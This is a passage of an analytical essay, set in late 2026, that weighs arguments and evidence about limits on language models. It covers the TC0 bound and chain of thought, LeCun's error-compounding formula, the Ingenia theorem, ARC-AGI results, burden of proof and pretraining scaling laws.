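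Minsky and Papert also proved a similar limit for detectors that can each look at only a limited number of points, anywhere in the image. To recognise connected figures on a grid of 100 by 100 points, a perceptron needs detectors that each look at many hundreds of points.

Adding another layer of units solves the puzzle of the bars. One unit fires if at least one link is down, another fires if both are down, and the output is yes when only the "at least one" unit fires. Minsky and Papert knew about networks with more layers, but their theorems didn't cover them. In a 1971 report to their funders, they admitted that "virtually nothing is known" about what such machines could compute, but said they believed one "can do little more than can a low order perceptron". They were wrong, though they had labelled it as a belief. In an expanded edition in 1988, they predicted that networks trained by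 gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error, would fail to scale up, but developers now train language models this way.

The theorem in Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* was correct, but the book's argument against deeper networks was never proved. Many people nevertheless took the book as a proof against neural networks in general, and some blame it for the decline in research on them in the 1970s. In Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*, Papert later told the story as a version of Snow White, with Minsky and himself as the huntsmen sent to kill the heroine.

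### One pass through a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which produce each token by passing the text so far through a fixed stack of layers. A model with 100 layers performs 100 rounds of calculation per token, however long the prompt is. Much of the work within a layer happens in parallel, but the layers run one after another.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a single pass through a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, provided that the numbers inside the model have limited precision. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a polynomial number of gates, including gates that take a majority vote. Majority gates are similar to perceptrons, so TC⁰ is roughly the set of problems that a fixed number of layers of perceptrons can solve. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*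 (2026), an overview of the field, essentially all known results place transformers that write no intermediate steps inside this class.

Suppose someone lines up five different cups, swaps pairs of them many times, and asks for the final order. Following the swaps one by one is easy, but the number of steps grows with the number of swaps. Most researchers believe that no TC⁰ circuit can find the final order for sequences of every length. They haven't proved it, so the practical meaning of Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem depends on a conjecture.

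A model can avoid the limit by writing down the order of the cups after each swap. It can then read the previous line and apply one swap, instead of working everything out in a single pass. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), by Merrill and Sabharwal, shows how much this writing adds. If the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the gain is slight. If it grows in proportion to the length, a transformer can do anything that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can do, including following the cups. With a polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, a result that *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) also reports. With no limit on steps, they can simulate any computer, using the written tokens as memory.

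Experiments fit the theory. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) tested tasks that are hard to do in parallel, including squaring a number repeatedly and combining rearrangements much like the cup swaps. Models were much more accurate when they could write intermediate steps, especially models with few layers.

Optimists can also read too much into these results. A proof that transformers can solve a problem shows that some setting of the parameters would work, but training may never find it. The limit on a single pass is about inputs of unlimited length, so a large model may still handle every length its users care about without writing anything down.

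A critic who cites the theorem to argue that language models can't work through long problems has to show that the product in question answers in a single pass. That was a fair description of many chatbots in 2022, but it doesn't fit reasoning models, which write thousands of tokens before they answer.

### Errors that compound

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued that language models are doomed because they are autoregressive, which means that they generate each token from the ones before it. *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, a page of notes in Japanese, reproduces the posts in which LeCun set out the argument. Let e be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. Then:

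probability that an answer of n tokens is correct = (1 − e)^n

If each token has an independent 1% chance of making the answer wrong, a 1,000-token answer has a 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%, chance of being correct. Halving the error rate to 0.5% raises that chance only to about 0.7%. LeCun accepted that training could lower the error rate but held that it could never remove the problem. He concluded that developers would have to build models that aren't autoregressive. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he was still calling autoregressive models "doomed" in September 2025.

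The algebra is correct, as *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) points out, but it applies only if errors are independent and the model can't recover from them. According to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025), LeCun acknowledged in a 2024 interview that independence was a strong assumption.

The share of answers that contain errors depends heavily on whether token errors are independent. Suppose a model misunderstands one question in ten and gets 10% of the tokens in that answer wrong, but makes no mistakes on the other nine. Its average error rate is 1% per token, the same as in LeCun's example, but 90% of its answers contain no errors.

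Recovery matters as much. Suppose that errors are independent but that, after a mistake, the model has a probability r of getting back on track at each token. The probability of being on track after n tokens is then:

r/(e + r) + [e/(e + r)] × (1 − e − r)^n

If r is 0, this is LeCun's formula. If r is above 0, the probability levels off at r/(e + r). The table shows the results when e is 0.01.

| Tokens written | No recovery | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 |
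|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 91% | 94% |
| 100 | 37% | 57% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 50% | 91% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 50% | 91% |

A model could learn to recover from its own mistakes by training on examples of them followed by corrections. Some people convinced by LeCun's argument doubted that anyone could collect enough examples, since people would have to write the corrections. But in reinforcement learning, a model produces its own attempts and earns a reward for a correct final answer even if it made mistakes along the way. Reasoning models trained this way often detect a mistake and backtrack.

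An outside checker helps even a model that never detects its own mistakes. If the checker can test only complete answers of 1,000 tokens, a model with a 1% chance of error per token (e = 0.01) will need about 23,000 attempts on average to produce a correct one. If the checker can instead test each block of 50 tokens, the model can rewrite only the blocks that fail. Each block is correct with probability 0.99^50, or about 61%, so the model will write about 1,650 tokens on average to produce 1,000 correct ones.

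The code behind the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is about 17 million lines long. If each line had carried a one-in-a-million risk of an unfixable mistake, the chance of getting them all right would have been about one in 24 million. Proof-checking software makes such a project feasible because it rejects faulty steps, which people or models can then rewrite.

LeCun's formula is a better guide where mistakes are permanent or nobody can detect them. An AI agent that has sent money to the wrong account can't get it back by generating more text, and no software can check a long historical essay the way it can check a proof. The argument therefore identifies a real difficulty for some uses, but it doesn't show that autoregressive models in general must fail at long tasks.

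### Learning human behaviour from data

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) was more ambitious. It tried to prove that nobody can build a human-like mind by machine learning in any realistic amount of time. In its thought experiment, an engineer called Dr. Ingenia has perfect data on how people behave and can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented.

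The data are pairs of a situation s and a behaviour b, drawn from a probability distribution D. Ingenia has to find an algorithm A, written as a program no longer than some limit K, that behaves in a human-like way slightly more often than chance:

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, Bₛ is the set that people might show in situation s, and n is the length of the description of the situation. If people might show only one of ten possible behaviours, random guessing scores 10%, and A has to do better by a margin ε(n). This margin may shrink as descriptions get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Ingenia may sometimes fail, as long as the probability of success doesn't shrink too fast either.

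According to the "Ingenia theorem", this problem is intractable even with such a low bar. More exactly, it is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. The proof starts from a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver gets samples of inputs labelled 0 or 1, with a promise that either a short, efficient program predicts the labels perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is intractable to tell which is true.

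Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could run it on samples from the puzzle and test the resulting program on fresh samples. If the program beat chance, a perfect program would have to exist, and if repeated attempts all failed, a perfect program almost certainly wouldn't exist. The method would therefore solve an intractable problem quickly, so no such method can exist.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the flaw in the step that hands the puzzle to the learning method. Ingenia's method only had to learn from human behaviour, but the puzzle's samples can come from any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, including ones that look nothing like human behaviour. The proof works if the method must handle any such distribution, but then it shows only that no method can learn everything,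 which computer scientists already knew. If the method only has to learn from human behaviour, van Rooij and colleagues haven't proved their claim.

Guerzhoy shows the problem by replacing human behaviour in the proof with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The same reasoning would then "prove" that no computer can learn to classify these photographs, though neural networks have done this well since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones, which takes only a few lines of code.

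Repairing the proof would require a mathematical description of human behaviour precise enough to show that it is hard to learn, and nobody has one. A defender might argue that people with pen and paper can carry out any algorithm, so human behaviour must include functions that are impossible to learn. Guerzhoy replies that people write down intermediate steps, and data that include these steps may make the learning much easier. He adds that people may only ever use algorithms similar to known ones, many of which already exist as published code. Some human outputs, such as a message encrypted with a secret random key, can't be predicted from data, but an AI doesn't need to predict those to be human-like.

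A repaired proof would also have to deal with the structure built into a learning method, which researchers call its inductive bias. Averaged over all possible problems, no method beats any other, but real problems aren't a random selection. Convolutional networks, for example, apply the same small detectors across a whole picture, which suits photographs because an object can appear anywhere in them. Minsky and Papert made a similar point in 1969, writing that "significant learning at a significant rate presupposes some significant prior structure". They added that this applies to people too, whose brains and cultures supply a great deal of structure. The Ingenia theorem doesn't show that no suitable structure for learning human-like intelligence exists, or that nobody will find one, though either could be true.

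Van Rooij and colleagues concluded from their theorem that AI systems built in the next few decades would be "decoys", wrong in exponentially many situations, and that building a mind piece by piece would fail too. If Guerzhoy is right about the proof, these conclusions lose their mathematical support, and I see no way to defend them using the theorem alone.

The theorem still supports a narrower conclusion, that no fast method can find every efficient program from samples of that program's behavior. This refutes the general principle behind one argument for optimism, which holds that the brain is a kind of computer, so a program that behaves like a person must exist, and a good learning method is bound to find it with enough data. Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved human-like AI to be inevitable, and doesn't claim to have proved that it is possible.

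### Hard in the worst case

Even if a problem is proven hard, the cases that arise in practice may be easy. If a problem is NP-hard and P and NP are different, every fast algorithm fails on some inputs, but those inputs may not be the ones people need to solve. The satisfiability problem, or SAT, is to decide whether some choice of true and false values meets every condition in a list. It is NP-hard in general, but a computer can solve it quickly if each condition involves only two variables. Guerzhoy compares the Ingenia argument to calling a particular SAT problem hard without checking whether it is one of the easy ones.

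Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is NP-hard, but in 2006 a team of mathematicians found a route through 85,900 points from the design of a computer chip and proved that no route was shorter.

Hardness results also mostly describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, and *10 quick takes about AGI* gives this as a reason not to use them to bound AI. Computer scientists would class an algorithm that takes 1.001^n steps as slow because it is exponential, and one that takes n^10 steps as fast because it is polynomial. But for an input of length 10,000, the first takes about 22,000 steps and the second takes 10^40.

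Cryptography is different because its designers choose problems whose typical cases are hard. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) observes that AI and other advances have brought most of the benefits people would expect if P equalled NP, but codes remain unbroken.

A proof that some errors are unavoidable doesn't show how common they are. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Yet in the 2000s, Microsoft researchers built a tool called Terminator that proved that many pieces of Windows software would finish their work. Turing's theorem is about programs that must always answer, and Terminator could return no answer for a program it couldn't analyse. Similarly, a proof that every language model must get some question wrong could hold for a model that errs on half of all questions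 or on one in a trillion, and a model that can decline to answer may avoid even that one error.

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. *Paradigms for computation* recounts that, long before language models, many intelligent people concluded from this that human creativity couldn't be computable, and that there were therefore things computers would never do. The physicist Roger Penrose argued that mathematicians can't be using any procedure they could know to be sound. But mathematicians make mistakes, and a computer doesn't have to be infallible to find a proof.

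### Which assumption to break

A limit theorem can help people get around the limit, because its assumptions show what they could change. The limit on transformers depends on a fixed number of layers and a single pass, so developers can try to avoid it by adding layers or passes.

*Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (2025) compares these options on questions that contain smaller questions the model must answer first. A transformer of fixed depth can't solve the task in a single pass, but it can if it writes about as many extra tokens as the question contains. A transformer can also solve it without writing these extra tokens if its depth grows with the logarithm of the question's length, so doubling the length adds only a fixed number of layers.

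Another option is to send the model's internal results through the same layers several times before it produces a token. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reports that such looped models can carry out any deterministic computation that written steps allow, in the same number of rounds. When the number of rounds grows only logarithmically, looped models can do more than written steps allow. But their intermediate steps are not in words, so researchers can't read them to look for bad behaviour.

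Looping also makes the theorem harder for outsiders to apply. Anyone can check Merrill and Sabharwal's proof, but a company may not disclose whether its latest model loops, so a critic may not be able to tell whether the limit applies to that model.

Developers have the information needed to apply the theorem and can use it to avoid wasting money. Suppose a model that must answer in a single pass loses track of the cups after 50 swaps. Its developer could pay for millions more training examples, and the model might then track 80. But if the conjecture about TC⁰ is right, the model will always fail on some longer sequence. Letting it write down the order after each swap would remove that limit and take only a few extra tokens per swap.

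## What past failures show, and who bears the burden of proof

Most sceptics infer from past failures that later models will fail too, and few have a proof that success is impossible. The strength of that inference depends on how likely the earlier models would have been to succeed if they had had the ability.

As with the failed medical exam, a failure under weak elicitation can be poor evidence of inability, and repeating the test may not help much. Suppose that a model with some ability would succeed on any one try with probability s, and that a model without it always fails. The likelihood ratio for n failures in a row is (1 − s)^n. If s is 50%, ten failures give a ratio of about 0.001, which is very strong evidence that the model lacks the ability. If a bad prompt or a short time limit cuts s to 2%, the same ten failures give a ratio of 0.82, and an observer who initially thought the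 model had a 50% chance of having the ability should lower that estimate only to 45%.

### The rule of three

Statisticians have a quick way to work out how much a run of failures rules out. If p is the chance of success on each independent try, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this equal to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. The upper bound is near 3% after a hundred failures and near 0.3% after a thousand.

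The rule also applies to perfect records. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave leading models 136 groups of easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, and the best models could answer at least one question in every group. By the rule of three, they could still fail every question in up to about 2.2% of such groups. The paper's slightly more cautious formula gives 2.7%.

The bound covers only the model, prompt and budget that the tester used. For example, on the official leaderboard for one of the puzzle games in ARC-AGI-3, no leading model had solved any level beyond the first. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same GPT-5.6 Sol model solved all six levels when the company let it keep its earlier reasoning between moves and compress long histories. A thousand more failures under the old settings would have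 lowered the bound to 0.3%, but that bound would not have applied to the new settings.

### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which many readers took as proof that reasoning models don't really reason. The team used puzzles because they could raise the difficulty one step at a time and check every move with a simulator. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten. The other puzzles involved jumping checkers, ferrying people across a river and rearranging blocks.

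The team compared reasoning models with similar models that answer without a long chain of thought. The ordinary models did as well or better on the easiest puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on harder ones. Beyond a certain puzzle size, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. Just before that point, the reasoning models began to write less, although they were well under their length limit. Giving them the procedure for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped.

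The team ran each puzzle 25 times, so even a score of zero is compatible with a success rate of up to about 11%. Critics had more serious objections. Alex Lawsen pointed out in a reply, written partly as a joke and with Claude's help, that the models couldn't have written out the largest solutions, because they had at most 64,000 tokens and a solution for 13 disks needs about 82,000 at ten tokens a move. Some of the river puzzles that the Apple team counted as failures also had no solution, because six or more pairs of people can't cross under the rules in a boat that holds three. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program to print the moves for 15 disks, models did well.

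Failures on the unsolvable puzzles are not evidence about a model's abilities. The output limit explains the failures on the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles but not those at ten disks, where the full list of moves would take only about 10,000 tokens. But the ten-disk failures are only weak evidence that a model doesn't understand the procedure. By LeCun's formula, a model that knows the procedure perfectly but slips on 1% of moves would almost never get all 1,023 moves right. The most telling result is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed to get three pairs across the river, which takes 11. A steady rate of slips can't explain this, because it would cause more failures on the longer puzzle.

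Later tests partly supported each side. In July 2025 Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues in Spain repeated two of the puzzles. When the river crossings were all solvable, models handled more than 100 pairs, but they still failed at around eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi, even when they could work in stages. In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues split a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi into single moves and had several copies of a small model vote on each one. Their system made all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. The collapse evidently depended on how people used the models, although a single model writing out the solution in one answer might still have failed.

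### ARC-AGI, from 0% to 100%

Each of François Chollet's original ARC-AGI puzzles shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In 2019 Chollet argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce skill with enough data. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills.

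Early results seemed to support this. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o about 5% in 2024, despite an enormous increase in scale. Then in December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 87.5%, at more than $1,000 per puzzle.

Harder versions followed, and each fell faster than the one before.

| Version | Introduced | Early score | Best score by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 98.5% (several models) |
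| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 24% (best contest entry, 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.51% (best model at launch) | 100% (GPT-6.2), or 81.2% on the standard setup (Claude Fable 5.2) |

The 24% comes from *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the annual contest, in which entrants' programs run on limited hardware. Most of the latest scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, a table kept by the foundation that runs the tests. In March 2026 the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) still reported that language models scored below 20% on ARC-AGI-2 but above 90% on many tests of knowledge. It concluded that broad knowledge and fluid reasoning were independent challenges. The gap was real for the models of the time, but by June Claude Fable 5 had scored 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2.

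ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with games that come with no instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal. Low scores are easy to misread because the scoring penalizes extra actions as well as failure. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced it, an AI that takes 100 actions on a level where the human baseline is 10 scores (10/100)², or 1%. GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% in July. A model could get that score by finishing every level in about 3.6 times the baseline number of actions, or by matching the baseline on about 8% of levels and failing the rest.

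The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the July result "scandalous", though it granted that the model was superb at mathematics and code. Eight weeks later, GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% on a setup that preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. On the standard setup, where it could carry forward only its own notes, it scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports both scores. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports a similar gap for GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 100% with preserved reasoning and 70.3% without it.

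Better software can raise the scores of older models too. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened in the game, and use it to plan. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 together reached 99% on the public games without any change to their parameters. That figure is somewhat inflated because the team used the stronger model to rerun games that had gone badly and kept the better score.

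AI systems' success on ARC-AGI refuted the claim that systems built on language models can't work out unfamiliar puzzles. It also weakened the idea that they succeed only by wasteful trial and error, since on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person tested. But it didn't refute the narrower claim that more pretraining alone would not be enough. The breakthrough on the first version came from a reasoning model, and ARC Prize (2025) considered such systems as important an invention as language models. Chollet's supporters can fairly say that this part of the argument survived, but it was little help in predicting what AI companies would achieve, because the companies didn't restrict themselves to pretraining.

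The scores also don't show that a model can learn any skill as efficiently as a person, which is how ARC Prize defines AGI. Companies don't disclose how much they train on similar puzzles, so outsiders can't tell how unfamiliar the games were. The contest gives clearer evidence. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on an openly available model that scored 87% on ARC-AGI-2 and 76% on ARC-AGI-3, without internet access or any training on the test games. Faisal also mentions a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 36% on ARC-AGI-2. Much of that test evidently requires far less than general intelligence.

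### The best case for limits

A single benchmark is a weak basis for predicting permanent failure. Weaknesses that have lasted through many generations of models are a better one, and Marcus (2025) argues from them in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*. He had warned in 2022 that the "scaling laws" were only observed regularities that might stop holding, and that they measured how well models predict words rather than comprehension. By February 2025 companies had spent far more on computing, but their models still suffered from "unreliability, hallucinations, and occasionally absurd reasoning". Grok 3 had 15 times the computing power of Grok 2 but still invented an earthquake and mislabelled the parts of a bicycle. Marcus expected extra reasoning time to help mainly in mathematics and coding, where developers can generate large amounts of verified training data.

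By ordinary induction, a fault that survives several large increases in scale will probably survive the next one. The weak point in this reasoning is the assumption that developers will keep changing only the scale.

*Humanity's First Exam*, which Google researchers published in November 2026, is a good test of the charge that models are unreliable. Its 544 questions come in groups of four close variants and ask things like how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Kelly and colleagues asked 18 models each question six times and estimated how often a model would get all four variants right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% on the stricter measure.

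So Marcus was right that unreliability would persist, but it is shrinking quickly. By the strict measure, GPT-6 Astra, from September, failed on 16.6% of the groups, and GPT-6.2 Astra, from November, failed on 7.6%. GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes are concentrated in a few questions. If its 2.2% error rate applied independently to every answer, it would get 16 in a row right only 70% of the time, but it did so 92% of the time.

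The exam can't show how often models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some earlier model had got wrong. Individual people also made mistakes, answering the original question from each group correctly 91% of the time, even after the team dropped every question that fewer than three of four people could answer. Nobody asked the same person 16 times, so we don't know whether people are more consistent than the best models.

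Marcus's complaint about the bicycle has held up well. Visual perception errors account for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning does little to prevent them. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its strict score rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and algorithmic tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones.

*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, an essay from November 2025, focuses mainly on data inefficiency. It compares AlphaStar, an AI that played the video game StarCraft II, with professional players. AlphaStar needed 60,000 years of simulated play. Even a professional who had played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have only 23 years of practice, so people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster. The essay gives AGI less than a 0.1% chance of arriving before the end of 2032.

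Training still takes far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so part of this argument stands. But a trained model may learn a new task quickly. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that three recent models improved substantially over ten games of a board game, almost as much as people did, which no earlier model had done. This result counts against the essay's view that models' skills are essentially frozen, though it covers only one game and doesn't show that a model could keep learning for years in a job.

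The essay also asked why language models had never produced a correct and novel idea in any scientific or academic field, and expressed doubt that a million times more data and computing would change that. This inference from past failures proved completely wrong within a year. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about networks, by July 2026, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

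On cost, the essay cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that scaling up reinforcement learning by as much again as companies had already done would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. Models improved enormously over the following year without anything like that much electricity, so the calculation can't have captured what progress required. The price of a given result can also fall steeply. Frieder's system needed four modest graphics processors and twelve hours for its whole ARC-AGI-2 run, whereas o3 had cost more than $1,000 per puzzle on the easier version. Marcus makes a different financial argument, that many AI companies will never earn back what they have invested, and cheap puzzle-solving doesn't refute it.

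*A Bear Case* (Thane Ruthenis, 2025) may be the most careful of these forecasts. It predicted that GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 would bring only "meaningless benchmark jumps", that reports of AI making discoveries by itself would prove misleading, and that the current approach would not produce AGI. Ruthenis also expected that longer reasoning would not lead to mathematics being "solved", but added that if it did, the other predictions might be invalid too. Mathematics isn't solved, but the proofs of 2026 come close enough that the rest of the forecast deserves much less confidence than it did. The prediction about AGI is still open. A commenter complained that the results Ruthenis would accept as refutation were practically AGI already. Another replied that easier tests, such as chess, had misled people before, so there might be no warning until the last moment. If that is right, the forecast is hard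 to refute in time to be useful.

### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is this mixed, people often argue about who has the burden of proof. The side that has it must supply evidence, and loses the argument if nobody does. In a criminal trial, for example, the prosecution has the burden, so the accused goes free if neither side proves anything.

The oldest rule puts the burden of proof on whoever makes an assertion, so only someone who says "I don't know" needs no evidence. A promoter can't meet that burden by saying "prove that it won't work". The rule also requires evidence from a sceptic who says "language models will never reach AGI", because a denial is still an assertion.

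Another rule, usually quoted in Carl Sagan's version, is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. It follows from Bayes' rule. A claim that starts with odds of 1 to 999 needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 999 just to reach even odds. But people disagree about which claims are extraordinary. Most readers would call AGI by 2032 extraordinary, but putting its chance below 0.1% is extraordinary too, since that requires near certainty about what seven years of research will produce. Someone who started at 10% would need evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 111 against AGI to get down to 0.1%, and a few persistent weaknesses in current models are not evidence that strong.

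The burden can also follow the cost of being wrong. Suppose a company claims that its next model will be able to break into well-defended computer networks without help. An investor could put in $10 million, gaining $30 million if the claim is true and losing the $10 million if it is false. The investment is worthwhile on average if the probability p satisfies:

30p > 10(1 − p)

So the investment is worthwhile only if p is above 25%. A safety regulator is deciding whether to require protective measures that cost $20 million and would prevent $2 billion of damage if the claim is true. The measures are worthwhile if 2,000p is more than 20 (in millions of dollars), so p only has to be above 1%. If both put the probability at 10%, the investor should keep the money and the regulator should require the measures, even though they agree about the evidence.

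They may also ask for different kinds of evidence. The investor wants to see the model succeed, probably at a price customers will pay. The regulator wants good reason to think the model can't do it before dropping the measures. By the rule of three, 300 failed break-ins would put the model's success rate below about 1% per try, but an attacker with 1,000 tries at 1% would almost certainly get in. The regulator should therefore ask for more tests, and for testers who tried hard to make the model succeed.

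This rule is easy to abuse because anyone can invent a catastrophe large enough to justify almost any precaution. High stakes lower the probability at which it makes sense to act, but they don't make the claim more likely, so the regulator still needs some evidence that 10% is a sensible figure.

People can reasonably disagree about how much evidence is needed before acting, but they should apply the same standard to evidence whichever side it supports. A sceptic who dismisses a successful demonstration as an anecdote shouldn't treat a single error, such as a mislabelled bicycle, as proof of a limit. Nor should an optimist accept a company's demonstration as sufficient while demanding mathematical proof from sceptics.

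Under probability theory, a person's belief before a test has to equal the average of the beliefs they would hold after each result, weighted by how likely they think each result is. Suppose a critic is 80% sure that models have some permanent limit and 90% sure that the next model will fail a test of it. If a failure would raise the critic's confidence to 85%, a pass has to lower it to 35%, because 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 35% = 80%. If the critic would still be 80% sure after a pass, they would also have to be 80% sure after a failure, so they can't count a failure as support.

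Anyone who treated GPT-5.6's 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3 in July as evidence of a deep limit had to become much less confident in September, when GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. Both scores depended on the software around the model, so that dependence isn't a reason to discount only the September score.

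## What a measured trend says about the future

AI systems went from near zero to near perfect on ARC-AGI-3 within months, but we can't infer from a fast rise how long progress will last or where it will lead. For that, optimists usually turn to pretraining loss, which falls in a regular way as developers use more computing power. To conclude from this trend that AI will change the world, one has to argue, with weaker evidence at each step, that more computing power lowers the loss, that a lower loss brings new abilities, and that those abilities have large effects outside the laboratory.

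### From computing power to loss

Researchers describe the trend with an equation called a scaling law:

L(C) = L∞ + aC^(−b)

L(C) is the pretraining loss of a model trained with computing power C. L∞ is the loss that would remain even with unlimited computing power, because some text, such as a random password, is impossible to predict. The number a sets the size of the loss that more computing power can remove, and b sets how quickly that loss shrinks as C grows.

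Suppose a developer trains three models by the same method, using 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 arithmetic operations, and measures losses of 1.30, 1.14 and 1.02. The first tenfold increase lowered the loss by 0.16 and the second by 0.12, three quarters as much. Under the scaling law, each further tenfold increase will lower the loss by three quarters as much as the one before. The developer can expect a loss of 0.93 at 10^23 operations and about 0.86 at 10^24. The fitted law is L(C) = 0.66 + 0.64C^(−0.125), where C is the number of operations in units of 10^20.

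Small errors matter a great deal in such a calculation. If the third loss had been 1.03 instead of 1.02, the same method would predict 0.90 at 10^24 operations, and L∞ would be 0.79 instead of 0.66. A scaling law is therefore much better for predicting the next model's loss than for predicting where progress will end.

Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, most of them then at OpenAI, made scaling laws famous in 2020. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI described fitting a scaling law to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. The equation accurately predicted GPT-4's loss on a sample of the company's own code. This is good evidence that a developer can predict loss from computing power, at least while it keeps to one training recipe.

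A scaling law doesn't show whether the training recipe behind it is a good one. Many developers followed the advice of the 2020 work and trained very large models on relatively little text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that smaller models trained on more text performed better for the same amount of computation. The earlier law still held, but it described an inefficient way to use computation.

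The law also doesn't include dates. To forecast a model's loss in 2028, a developer has to assume how much computing power it will have by then and how much its methods will improve. A chart of loss against date combines the law with both of these changes, so it is harder to extrapolate than a chart of loss against computing power.

### The loss curves of late 2026

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published a chart of the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models over time. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and is below 0.8 for the most recent models. These differences look small because the scale is logarithmic. A log-perplexity of 0.99 means the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%. The probability is about 40% at 0.91 and 45% at 0.8.

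Two days later Cotra and Denain published METR's analysis, which fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. They left the unreleased internal model out of the fit. The loss fell by 0.022 per year before the break and by 0.156 per year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. A fall of 0.1 would take about four and a half years at the earlier rate and less than eight months at the later one.

The figure of seven is uncertain. METR puts the increase at between four and ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. About a dozen models are too few to measure the bend in the trend precisely, especially when most of them came before it.

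On 4 December Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to 机器之心's Chinese account, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the curve runs from the first Claude model in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model has a much lower loss than those before it, and a clearly higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model.

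METR then updated its post. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because OpenAI's loss had been fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's had already been falling.

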